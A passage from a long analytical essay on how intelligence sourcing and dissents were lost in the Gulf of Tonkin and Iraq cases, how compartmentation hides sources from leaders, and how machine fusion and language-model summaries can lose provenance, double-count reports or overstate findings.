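Officials elsewhere kept their doubts to themselves. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later recalled that he and his colleagues had orders to give only the facts and not to discuss the nature of the evidence. He said everyone knew that Johnson did not like uncertainty.

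After the air strikes, the NSA issued summaries that left less room for doubt than the original intercepts. In one, its analysts claimed that North Vietnamese communications showed "irrefutably" that the boats had fought the destroyers, and quoted the line "Khoai had met the enemy", apparently about a squadron commander. San Miguel had translated that line as an instruction for what a torpedo boat must do when it met the enemy, and the North Vietnamese had sent it hours after the supposed battle. An earlier summary reported that two aircraft, presumably North Vietnamese, had shadowed the destroyers. But a merchant ship had reported two single-propeller planes, which were probably American. The agency's rules required source notes in such summaries, but these had none, and Hanyok needed extensive research to trace the fragments.

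McNamara found the "irrefutable" summary insufficient, and a Pentagon representative asked the NSA for more. The agency sent urgent requests to its listening posts, which had nothing to add. McNamara's question exposed a gap, but he asked it on 6 August, the day after the bombing. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with only two senators against, giving Johnson wide freedom to use force in Southeast Asia.

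In October, an NSA officer compiled a chronology of the incident. It contained six of the 59 intelligence products that Hanyok identified as relevant to the supposed attack. All six suggested North Vietnamese aggression, and the chronology included none of the reports on the salvage work. It went to only ten recipients at first, but the NSA used it to answer Senate investigators in 1968 and 1975.

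In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, disputed part of this account. He accepted that there had been no attack and that the translation had merged two reports, but denied that the agency had kept intercepts from the administration. It had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and one manager remembered that officials had wanted all the intercepts to do their own analysis. Giles considered the chronology an internal history. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that the covering memorandum did not describe it that way. He also pointed out that the agency's analysts had responded to a solid report about towed boats with pure speculation.

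Giles may be right that the contradictory reports went out. Even so, an official who received them would have had to find the towing report among the others, recognise the boat's number and see that the report invalidated the warning. Leaders rely on analysts to do that for them. Hanyok found no conspiracy and did not think White House pressure explained the agency's conduct. He thought its staff believed the attack had happened and rationalised away the contrary evidence.

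It's harder to say whether better intelligence would have prevented the bombing. Hanyok finds it difficult to imagine the strikes without the intercepts. But Johnson had approved the strikes before the translation arrived, and McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor", although they justified the decision. Johnson's officials had also drafted a war resolution in June, and he was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, a noted hawk.

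Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same gulf. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but also ordered a search of the area, which found no wreckage. Intercepts showed the North Vietnamese telling their ships to avoid provocation. This time Johnson did not retaliate. He already had his resolution and so had less to gain from a strike, but he was evidently able to wait when no intercept seemed to settle the question.

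### Three claims about Iraq

The intelligence agencies approved the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in October 2002. Raw reports went through more stages before reaching its readers than they had in the Gulf of Tonkin case. Democratic senators had asked for the estimate that September, and analysts wrote it in under three weeks. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major key judgements overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them.

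The classified October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons became public in stages. The White House released a summary on 18 July 2003, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006). When the National Security Archive (2004) requested the whole estimate, the CIA returned 93 pages, only 14 of which had text. The Black Vault's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction, October 2002* collects fuller versions from 2015 and 2018. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the 2003 extracts, which include the dissents on aluminium tubes and drones but none on mobile laboratories, the claim with the weakest source.

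The analysts stated as fact that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents, and hedged only their estimate of how much these could produce. Nearly all the information came from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him but did not let American intelligence officers do so. The Germans passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent almost a hundred reports to American analysts. In 2005, the presidential commission on weapons intelligence concluded that Curveball had invented the story.

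A hundred reports can look like a great deal of evidence to a reader who does not know they came from one man. There were a few other sources, but the DIA had already judged one of them a fabricator in May 2002 and failed to withdraw his report, which analysts then used in the estimate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 after spending several days at the CIA checking his speech. Some CIA officers later said they had warned their superiors about Curveball, but the superiors said they did not remember this. Either way, nobody told Powell. He had asked the right people, but the doubts had not reached them.

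The argument over the aluminium tubes was much more visible. Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and the CIA thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's experts thought conventional military uses were more plausible. In a paper held by the National Security Archive, they noted that the tubes closely resembled the casings of earlier Iraqi rockets. Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes in 1996.

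The agencies settled the matter by a vote in which roughly ten agencies had one vote each, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons. The DIA, the NSA and several military intelligence agencies sided with the CIA. The Energy Department, which was responsible for developing America's own centrifuges, was in the minority with the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). Such a vote gives an agency of code-breakers as much weight on centrifuge design as an agency with centrifuge engineers, and a reader told only that "most agencies" agreed can't tell that this happened.

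The Energy Department's position was also easy to misread. Its analysts agreed with the majority, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. But they rejected the majority's main physical evidence, because they thought Iraq probably did not want the tubes for centrifuges. Their dissent appeared in the key judgements as one sentence in brackets, directly after the majority's claim of "compelling evidence".

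INR went further and did not think the evidence made a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It considered artillery rockets the most likely use for the tubes and gave reasons that a leader could follow, including the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and the lack of secrecy in buying them. This dissent had its own section at the end of the key judgements, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it.

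INR also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but these doubts were much harder to find. The estimate described the reports on page 24 but gave INR's view that they were "highly dubious" on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. In January 2003, Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government.

The analysts also wrote that Iraq was developing a drone probably intended to deliver biological weapons. The US Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance disagreed, saying the drone's small size strongly suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could in principle carry a biological or chemical agent. The Air Force had more experience with drones than most of the agencies that outvoted it. Its objection appeared in the key judgements, but several points below the claim it disputed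 and after a warning that Iraqi drones could threaten the United States if someone brought them close enough.

### From the classified estimate to the white paper

On 4 October 2002, days after approving the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. Paul Pillar, who helped write it, later said he regretted his part because its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war. Many judgements in the two documents are nearly identical, so readers can easily see what the drafters removed.

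| Subject | Classified key judgements | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | "We judge" that Iraq has continued its weapons programmes | Iraq has continued its weapons programmes |
| Gaps | Analysts "lack specific information on many key aspects" | No such admission; Iraq hides large parts of its effort |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy and INR dissent by name; INR gives its reasons | "Some" specialists think the tubes are for conventional weapons |
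| Drones | The Air Force dissents by name and gives its reason | "Most analysts" think the drone is for biological weapons |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Mobile laboratories | Stated as fact, with no source | Stated as fact, with no source |
| Confidence | A list of high, moderate and low confidence judgements | No list |

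Secrecy might explain why the drafters removed intelligence sources and perhaps the names of agencies, but not why they removed "we judge", which reveals nothing secret. Readers of the white paper could still learn that experts disagreed about the tubes, but not that the doubters included the department that built centrifuges. The phrase "most analysts" implied that a minority disagreed about the drones, but readers could not tell that the minority was the Air Force or what it argued. The white paper left out nothing more about the mobile laboratories, because the drafters of the key judgements had already omitted the source.

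Bush received a one-page President's Summary as well as the estimate. The page stayed secret, but the journalist Murray Waas reported in the *National Journal* in 2006 that it included the Energy and State Departments' view of the tubes. George Tenet, the CIA's director, had said in a statement to the New York Times for *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004) that the agencies had shared "alternative views" on the tubes with the administration, and that he had made clear that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one. The tubes dissent therefore seems to have reached the president in the summary, although a single page on the whole estimate had little room for the reasons behind it.

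### Confidence without reasons

The Iraq estimate ended its key judgements with a list of confidence levels, which might have helped a hurried reader, but a research paper released by ODNI (2024) describes them as unexplained. Analysts had seldom used such explicit labels before the controversy over Iraq, and in the early 2000s they used them without clear definitions or criteria.

The analysts had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although they admitted in the same document that they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. Iraqi deception could therefore explain the lack of evidence, which hardly lowered their confidence.

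Some confidence labels in the 2002 Iraq estimate also covered several claims. One high-confidence item was that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs". The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disputed the nuclear part, but the list of confidence levels mentioned its dissent only under a moderate-confidence item. That item combined the claims that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. A leader could not tell whether "moderate" applied to what Iraq had in 2002 or to the forecast.

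The low-confidence items included whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States or share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda, questions central to whether Iraq was an urgent danger. In the text, the analysts wrote that Iraq for now appeared to be "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States. The white paper omitted this judgment, which Tenet released in a letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman on 7 October, a few days before Congress voted.

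### Would visible doubts have stopped the war?

Pillar, who holds that intelligence counts for little in decisions to go to war, thinks the doubts would not have stopped the White House. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that no one in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. The timing supports his view, since Dick Cheney, the vice-president, declared that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in August 2002, about five weeks before the agencies approved the estimate. The administration hadn't asked for the estimate and apparently received the dissent on the tubes without changing course.

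It also seems that few leaders read the full text. A senior White House official told reporters in July 2003 that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole estimate. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary, according to congressional aides who guarded the classified copies. These figures don't cover people who relied on a briefing, but a dissent on page 84 could have directly influenced very few leaders.

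Members of Congress are a better test than the White House of whether knowing the doubts would have changed the decision, because many of them had not decided on war months earlier. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the classified estimate, was troubled by how far the public version differed from it, and voted against the war. Jay Rockefeller, also on the committee, voted for it. He said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorised the war by such a margin if it had known at the time of the vote what it had since learned.

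Rockefeller's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by 2004 he knew that Iraq had no stockpiles. In 2002, even from honestly labelled intelligence, he could have learned only that the evidence was thin. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better analysis would probably have led to the same main conclusion, but with less certainty. The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23, so 28 senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. Some might have done so if they had known about Curveball, but others had political reasons to vote yes a month before an election.

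Doubts could also have mattered in some other countries. France and Germany opposed the invasion anyway, and the Security Council never approved it. Britain is a more plausible case, because Tony Blair's government based its argument on Iraq's weapons and asked the House of Commons to vote on the war in March 2003. British assessments had a similar weakness, because most of the relevant experts could not see one of the source reports behind them. The Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149, so again many members would have had to change their votes to defeat it.

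The evidence is therefore fairly strong that more candid intelligence would not have changed Bush's mind. The evidence is much less clear for the legislators whose support he wanted, who were probably easier to persuade. Most of them relied on summaries, briefings and the white paper, which was the version of the intelligence with the fewest caveats.

People did all of this without machine learning. Linguists joined the two messages in 1964, and analysts and editors removed the sources and dissents in 2002. A fair test of machine fusion is whether it loses more of this information than they did.

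## How much of the sourcing does secrecy already hide from leaders?

Intelligence agencies hid sources from leaders long before AI models could obscure them, usually for good reason. If an aide leaked that the warning about Country A's missiles came from an officer in the supply branch, Country A's investigators might have only a few dozen people to question. Agencies therefore limit who can learn about a source, even among people they trust.

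### Who may see what

Agencies restrict secret information to people who need it for their work, whatever their rank or clearance. They call this practice compartmentation and the requirement "need to know". A clearance shows that a government has vetted someone and trusts them with secrets up to a certain level, but it doesn't entitle them to any particular report. To see the most sensitive material, they must also join a named compartment, which might cover a single agent or interception programme.

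Under ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009), an American analyst who finds that a relevant report exists can ask for its contents. The request goes to a steward, a senior official at the agency that holds the report. The steward should presume that the analyst needs it, and can refuse only on specific grounds, such as a danger to the source that clearly outweighs the need. But an agency head can exempt a report from searches if confirming that it exists would put the source at risk, and analysts who don't know about a report can't request it.

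Originator control, marked ORCON in the United States, lets the agency that produced a report decide who else receives it. The rule took effect on 5 October 1975 and soon became a "special concern", according to the CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, recipients can share an ORCON report within their own agency and with officials who directly support their department's secretary. They need the originator's permission to send it further, or to take operational or legal action on it.

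A tearline is a version of a report that gives its substance without identifying the source or method, so that more people can read it. A tearline for the missile warning might read, "Country A may move its mobile missiles within ten days." For unevaluated reports of threats inside the United States, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires writers to state how credible the source is. The only two standard labels are "undetermined" and "potentially credible", so even with a label, a reader wouldn't know why the supply officer might be wrong.

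Even in a full assessment, the description of a source may be vague. ODNI requires analysts to take descriptions of secret sources from the original reports and to explain any substantial change. If the collecting agency wrote only "a source with indirect access", the analyst may know nothing more. When agencies prepare a less secret version of an assessment, they can make the sourcing vaguer or remove it, but they must keep the fully sourced version on file.

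People can lift each of these restrictions, at different speeds.

| Restriction | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Steward's refusal to share a report | The steward, then review boards at both agencies, then the Director of National Intelligence | Up to 40 working days before the Director receives the case; faster if urgent |
| Originator control | The originating agency; the Director on appeal | Three days, usually seven at most; 24 hours if time is critical |
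| Missing or inadequate tearline | The originating agency, then its head, then the Director | Seven days; 24 hours if urgent |
| Vague source descriptor | In practice, the agency that collected the report | No set time |

The 40 days are the sum of the steps in ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009). The steward has ten working days to explain a refusal, the boards have fifteen to consult, negotiate and send the case up, and ODNI staff have another fifteen to prepare it. The total is eight weeks, more than four times as long as the Cuban missile crisis. The rules allow an expedited review but set no fixed deadline for it. Under the president's order on classified information, a request counts as an emergency if it concerns an imminent threat to life and needs an answer within eight hours. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists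 the main directives on sharing and tearlines, with a notice that officials are reviewing the agencies' policies.

A president doesn't have to follow these procedures and can tell an agency head to explain a source that afternoon. Compartmentation mainly restricts the analysts and advisers whom the president would ask to judge the explanation. A leader can therefore have access to a source but no one qualified to say whether it makes sense, as happened in London in September 2002.

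### A new source on trial

Tony Blair's government was then preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. John Scarlett, who led the drafting, chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of the British agencies and other senior officials agree assessments. On 11 September the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) issued a report that Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents and had built more facilities to make them. Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, told Scarlett that the service was close to a breakthrough.

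According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), which examined Britain's part in the war, SIS warned readers that the source was unproven by describing him as "a new source on trial with direct access". But SIS was not in contact with the person who supposedly had this access. It got its information through an intermediary and did not make that clear in its report.

Dearlove personally approved the distribution, which covered about a dozen named officials. It did not include Brian Jones, who ran the Defence Intelligence Staff branch that dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His analysts thought Iraq had probably gone on making chemical agents, but they had seen no intelligence that showed it and objected to the certainty of the dossier's language. Jones put the concerns in writing on 19 September. His managers replied that a report he could not see justified the wording. Tony Cragg,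 the deputy chief of defence intelligence, had not been on the SIS list either, so some of those who relied on the report to answer Jones may have known it only at second hand.

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of the intelligence in 2004. According to passages quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, SIS's own technical experts had taken only a preliminary view that the service should issue the report. Nobody showed it to the few people in British intelligence who could form an all-round technical judgement. Butler's committee accepted that a promising new source needed protection, but found no evidence of an "insuperable obstacle" to letting the defence experts read the report. The committee added that the JIC had no reason to know that those experts had not checked it.

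Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that nothing from the source went into the dossier, whereas Scarlett called the report influential. Both could be right, since the report may have made the dossier's drafters surer of the facts they had without adding new ones. An SIS officer wrote in April 2003 that the government had not used the material publicly, but had used it to "give assurance" that Iraq was still producing chemical weapons. A reader searching the published dossier would have found no trace of the source.

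Blair knew much more about the source than Jones did. On 12 September, Dearlove and a colleague told him about the source's background, access and relationship with the sub-source who was supposed to have the inside knowledge. Dearlove later said he had stressed how important the source might become, and also told Blair the source remained unproven. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, noted in his diary that SIS was confident the material was real. The Inquiry, as quoted in BBC News' *Chilcot report*, thought Dearlove's personal intervention added weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated.

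Blair could have asked what the experts on chemical weapons thought of the report, even without knowing the source's name. That was probably the most useful question he could have asked, but the Inquiry's account of the meeting does not record anyone asking it.

The same secrecy then slowed the correction. By mid-February 2003, a month before the invasion, SIS had discovered that the intermediary had been lying for some time, but it did not tell the prime minister's office. In April it reissued the material to a wider group that included the defence analysts. It added that one detail, glass spheres filled with chemical agent, was "remarkably similar" to a weapon in the film *The Rock*. A recipient had noticed the resemblance the previous September, when SIS sent out that detail in a second report, too late to affect the dossier. The Inquiry found no evidence that SIS had told the other original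 readers about the resemblance.

In June 2003, SIS officers finally met the alleged sub-source, who denied providing any of the intelligence. SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July but did not send the notice to Blair's office. Blair learned of the withdrawal through the Butler review in 2004.

### The difference between withheld and unrecoverable

A sceptic could argue that a model that obscures sources makes little difference to leaders, because they have always relied on sources they could not see. Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that he would very rarely have discussed sources with ministers at all. Scarlett, the chairman of the JIC, told the inquiry that at one stage even he and his assessments staff had not known the details of important sourcing on Iraq, or how many separate lines of reporting lay behind it. He was still asking about this just before the war, so a prime minister had little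 chance of knowing.

A sceptic could also argue that a leader who accepts an unseen agent's report is trusting the service that vetted him, and that trusting a model because engineers have tested it against past events may be no worse. Human vetting can fail badly, as it did with Curveball, the engineer who made up claims about mobile laboratories in Iraq.

A claim's source can be hidden in two ways. Its provenance is withheld when somebody knows where the claim came from but will not, or may not, tell the reader. Its provenance is unrecoverable when no person or surviving record can connect the claim to its source. A leader can uncover the source by giving an order only in the first case.

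In the British case, SIS withheld the provenance from Jones, but it knew who the intermediary was and whom he claimed to be quoting, so its officers could find the sub-source nine months later and ask him. When he denied the story, they knew which reports to withdraw, and Butler's committee could trace how those reports had affected the dossier.

Suppose a model had been given the report of 11 September along with several hundred others and had returned "chemical agent production under way, 0.9". Without lineage records, SIS could still have learned that its intermediary was a liar, but nobody could have said whether the 0.9 depended on his reports, and withdrawing them would not have corrected it. Even if Blair had ordered his officials to explain the number, they could not have done so.

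The reply has limits, because people can also lose track of where intelligence came from. Agents die, and the NSA no longer has the decrypted Vietnamese text behind its faulty translation of August 1964. A leader also has to order an explanation to benefit from one. SIS knew before the invasion that it had been deceived, but Blair didn't ask and SIS didn't tell him. In a crisis that lasts minutes, an explanation available the next day may not help a leader.

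The sceptic is right that leaders usually see little of the sourcing, but overlooks that they can find out more when a decision is important enough for them to insist, and that an inquiry can find out more afterwards. Machine fusion would prevent this only where it leaves nobody who knows the source, so its effect depends on how often that happens.

### When a model reads across compartments

Machine fusion is most attractive when it combines material that different agencies keep apart, but secrecy rules also cause the most trouble in those cases. A document that draws on several secrets usually takes the classification of the most secret one. Originator control (ORCON) can restrict the readership further. Under ODNI's rules, an analytic product that contains any ORCON information can go only to people authorised to receive that information, unless the originator agrees to wider distribution.

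Suppose twelve people are allowed to read the supply officer's report on Country A, and thirty are allowed to read an ORCON intercept of the missile force's radio traffic. If four people are on both lists, only those four may see a model's output that draws on both sources, even if the intercept hardly affected the answer.

With a written assessment, an analyst can often solve this by cutting the sentence about the officer and sending out the rest. But to remove one report's influence from "launchers preparing to move, 0.87", engineers would have to run the model again without that report. This could be worth doing anyway, because if the score fell to 0.4, the four readers would learn how much depended on one man's hearsay. Sending both scores to a wider audience would reveal that an important secret source existed, though.

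These controls also depend on knowing where information came from. Someone who wants an originator's permission has to know who the originator is. ODNI requires agencies to tell tearline readers promptly when they change their view of a source's credibility, which they can do only if they know which tearlines drew on that source. If officials can't recover a model's inputs, they might restrict everything it produces or release a secret without realising it.

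Many AI systems answer questions by retrieval. Software searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. To respect compartments, the software must check the user's access before the model reads anything, because a model that has read a secret passage may paraphrase it. No such check can filter what a model learned in training, so the safest course is to limit a model trained on secret reports to people with access to all of them.

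In the technical specification *ORCON Need-To-Know Access*, ODNI tried to write originator control as rules that computers can apply to people and other software. It did so because local systems had interpreted the agreements differently and reached inconsistent decisions. A retrieval system that inherited those inconsistencies might deny someone a document that another agency's system would let them read.

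Even when the filter works perfectly, two people can ask the same system the same question and get different answers. Suppose a president's adviser and a defence ministry analyst both ask whether Country A is about to move its missiles. The adviser has access to the supply officer's report, and the system answers "probably". The analyst does not, and the system answers that the fuel trucks fit the yearly exercise. Both answers are fluent and seem complete, so when the adviser and analyst meet, each may think the other has misjudged the same evidence.

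Jones at least knew that his managers were relying on a report he hadn't seen, so he knew why they disagreed. A retrieval system could similarly warn users that it had left out documents they aren't allowed to read. But it couldn't do so for reports that an agency had exempted from searches, because the warning would confirm that they existed. For the most sensitive sources, the system would have to hide the difference between the two answers.

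The adviser would also be in much the same position as Blair, with the fuller answer but no expert allowed to check it. One remedy might be for someone with access to everything to ask the question at both levels and compare the answers. Members of ODNI's review boards already have such access, including to reports exempt from searches, unless the Director restricts it. Their job includes getting information to the analysts who need it, so they could at least tell the adviser that the analyst had never seen the officer's report.

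## How does machine fusion lose track of sources?

Machine fusion can produce a claim that nobody can trace to its sources, whereas if secrecy keeps a source from a leader, somebody in the agency can usually still name it. How often fusion does this depends on how engineers build the system. A typical system takes in reports, matches the people and objects they mention, combines the evidence, and then ranks and summarises the results, and the record of sources can be lost at any of these steps. Engineers sometimes choose not to keep a record they could have kept, but some methods don't produce one at all.

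Engineers can fuse intelligence by several methods, and a single system may mix them. In rule-based fusion, people write instructions such as "raise the alert if fuel trucks reach a garrison and its radio traffic doubles within a day". In learned sensor fusion, a neural network turns images, radar returns and radio signals into long lists of numbers, called features, and combines them using patterns learned from training examples. With retrieval, a language model summarises the passages that a search finds.

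Fusion by rules is the easiest to trace, because anyone can read a rule and see which facts triggered it. But someone has to think of every important pattern in advance. Even so, expert systems, an older form of AI that usually works by rules, can still play an important role, according to *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force.

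### Taking in reports and matching names

A fusion system first converts each report into a form it can process. The supply officer's warning about Country A might become a database row with a place, a date, an event and a type of source. If the row has no field for "heard it from a colleague" or "hopes for resettlement", the system loses those facts before it combines any reports. The same thing happens when image-recognition software turns a satellite photograph into "fuel truck, 0.91" and the system discards the picture. An analyst can no longer check whether the truck might be carrying water.

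This loss is almost always a design choice, because a system can keep the original and link every row to it. Warren and colleagues stress that datasets need the right metadata (information about each item, such as its origin and date). The only facts a system can't keep are those nobody wrote down, such as a case officer's feeling that her agent was nervous.

The software must then decide which reports concern the same person or thing. An intercept might mention a "Colonel Daro" and an agent might describe a "Col. Darrow" of the missile force. A rule could match them if the ranks agree and the spellings differ by no more than two letters. A learned matcher would instead return a score, and the system would merge the records if the score passed a threshold.

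If the two colonels are different men, the merged record might show one officer visiting a garrison and a fuel depot on the same day, which looks like preparation for a move. People make this mistake too, as NSA staff did in August 1964 when they joined two unrelated North Vietnamese messages. Hanyok could separate the messages decades later because the listening post's original reports had survived. Engineers can give later readers the same chance by keeping both records and the matching score, since nobody can undo the mistake from the merged record alone.

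The opposite error, counting one source as two, is harder to prevent. Suppose the supply officer also talks to an allied intelligence service, which passes on his story under its own codename for him. The software has two codenames, so it counts two sources. Better matching may not help, because both services have disguised him on purpose. Someone with access to both agent files could spot the duplicate, but the system can't unless the services give it those files.

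### Counting one report twice

Circular reporting does more damage than people tend to expect. Suppose analysts give a 10 per cent chance that Country A will move its missiles, then receive a report that is five times likelier to reach them if a move is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds of a move by five, from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, which raises the probability to 36 per cent. If the same report arrives again by another route and the system treats it as new, it multiplies the odds by five again, and the probability rises to 74 per cent.

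| Times the system counts the report | Odds of a move | Probability | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |
| Once | 5 to 9 | 36% | Unlikely |
| Twice | 25 to 9 | 74% | Likely |
| Three times | 125 to 9 | 93% | Very likely |

One man's hearsay has raised the judgement from "unlikely" to "very likely". If three officers had reported independently, 93 per cent would be the right answer, so a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell good corroboration from a copying error. In a rule-based system, an engineer could find the three multiplications and ask where each report came from. A neural network might also respond more strongly to repeated reports, but it has no separate step for each one that an engineer could inspect.

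Engineers who work with robots and sensors know this problem well. They measure an estimate's precision by its variance, the average squared error they expect, with a smaller variance meaning a more precise estimate. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates. Each robot combines the estimate it receives with its own as if the two were unrelated.

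Suppose two robots each start with one independent measurement of variance 1. After the first message, the receiving robot calculates a variance of 1/2, which is correct. Its reply lowers the other robot's calculated variance to 1/3, and the next two messages produce 1/5 and 1/8. Neither robot has measured anything new, and the true variance can't fall below 1/2. Two allied agencies that kept citing each other's assessments could become more and more certain in the same way.

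### Combining evidence of unknown origin

If engineers can't find out how far two estimates depend on each other, they can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. The 2025 paper *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* cites work by J. K. Uhlmann on the underlying problem from 1996, so the method is not a response to modern AI. It rests on a small change to the usual formula. For two estimates with variances A and B and independent errors, the combined variance V is given by:

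1/V = 1/A + 1/B

In covariance intersection, the engineer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and uses this formula instead:

1/V = w/A + (1 − w)/B

The weights add up to one, so shared evidence can't count more than once in total. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the method with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The usual formula gives a combined variance of 1/2, whereas covariance intersection gives 1 whatever the weights. That is correct if the second estimate is a copy of the first, but if the two are independent, the correct variance is 1/2 and the method loses half the available precision. With ten independent estimates, it would lose nine-tenths.

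Covariance intersection does better when sources have different strengths. Suppose radar locates a launcher with a typical error of 1 kilometre from east to west but 3 kilometres from north to south, and a radio fix has the opposite strengths. If their errors are independent, combining them in the usual way gives an error of about 0.95 kilometres in each direction. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 1.3 kilometres, which is less precise but still much better than an error of 3 kilometres in one direction.

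The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the loss of precision modest, while *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the method's estimate of the error is very conservative. Both descriptions can be right, since the loss depends on how the sources overlap. Agencies will often know that two reports share some evidence without knowing how much. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes such partial knowledge as an active area of research.

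The same idea applies to the missile warning. If the system gives each of the two reports a weight of one half, it multiplies the odds by the square root of five twice, or five in total, and the probability stays at 36 per cent. This is right if both reports came from the supply officer. But if they came from two officers who had never met, the right answer is 74 per cent, and a leader who sees 36 per cent might wait when there is good reason to act.

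Covariance intersection therefore limits the damage from lost provenance but does not recover the provenance itself. A system that recorded each report's source could drop duplicates and give every independent report its full weight. The method also does not help when a single report is false, because it relies on each estimate including an accurate figure for its own error.

### When the sources work only together

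A learned sensor-fusion system's score can depend on a combination of sources, a problem that better record-keeping can't fully solve. Suppose a network uses satellite images and radio traffic to give a score of 0.87 to the claim that launchers at garrison three are preparing to move. The score falls to 0.20 if engineers remove the images, the radio traffic, or both.

Each source seems to account for 0.67 of the score, but the whole increase was only 0.67. The images and the radio traffic mattered only in combination, so no single figure for the images' share is correct. Engineers can agree on a convention for dividing the credit, but a different convention would give a different figure.

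Human analysts also draw conclusions from clues that mean little separately, but they can usually explain the link. For example, an analyst might say that the trucks became important once the radio traffic showed that crews had returned early from leave. The network's features are unlabeled numbers, so the tests could show the leader that both sources were necessary, but not why.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by giving each sensor its own model and combining only the final scores. An analyst can then see, for example, that the image model gave 0.9 and the radio model 0.3, a disagreement that a single output would not show. Separate scores resemble the direct sensor feeds that helped duty officers dismiss the false missile warning of June 1980. However, separate models may miss faint patterns that appear only when one network processes all the raw data together. An agency that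 chooses the single network for its greater sensitivity gives up some ability to explain its warnings, and it should at least tell its leaders so.

### Ranking and summarising

A retrieval system may hold thousands of reports but pass only a few passages to the language model. The search software ranks passages by how closely they match the question. If a minister's adviser asks whether Country A is about to move its missiles, a passage about moving missiles will probably rank above one about fuel deliveries for a yearly exercise. Several copies of the supply officer's report might also fill the top places, leaving no room for the defence ministry's objection.

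Some of this loss is unavoidable because any short answer must leave something out. But engineers can remove duplicates, search for contrary evidence and keep a list of the passages that were left out. The list matters because the model's summary will read just as smoothly when an objection ranked too low to be included.

The summary itself can then lose qualifiers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals. They checked whether each of the 4,900 resulting summaries made a broader claim than the original by changing a specific group to a whole category, the past tense to the present, or a finding to a recommendation.

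In one example, researchers reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a claim that the drug was an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the doses, the time limit and the comparison. An intelligence summary could similarly turn "fuel trucks were at two of five garrisons on Tuesday" into "Country A is fuelling its missile garrisons".

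The results below cover the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 per cent of the originals contained a broad conclusion of this kind.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
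| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

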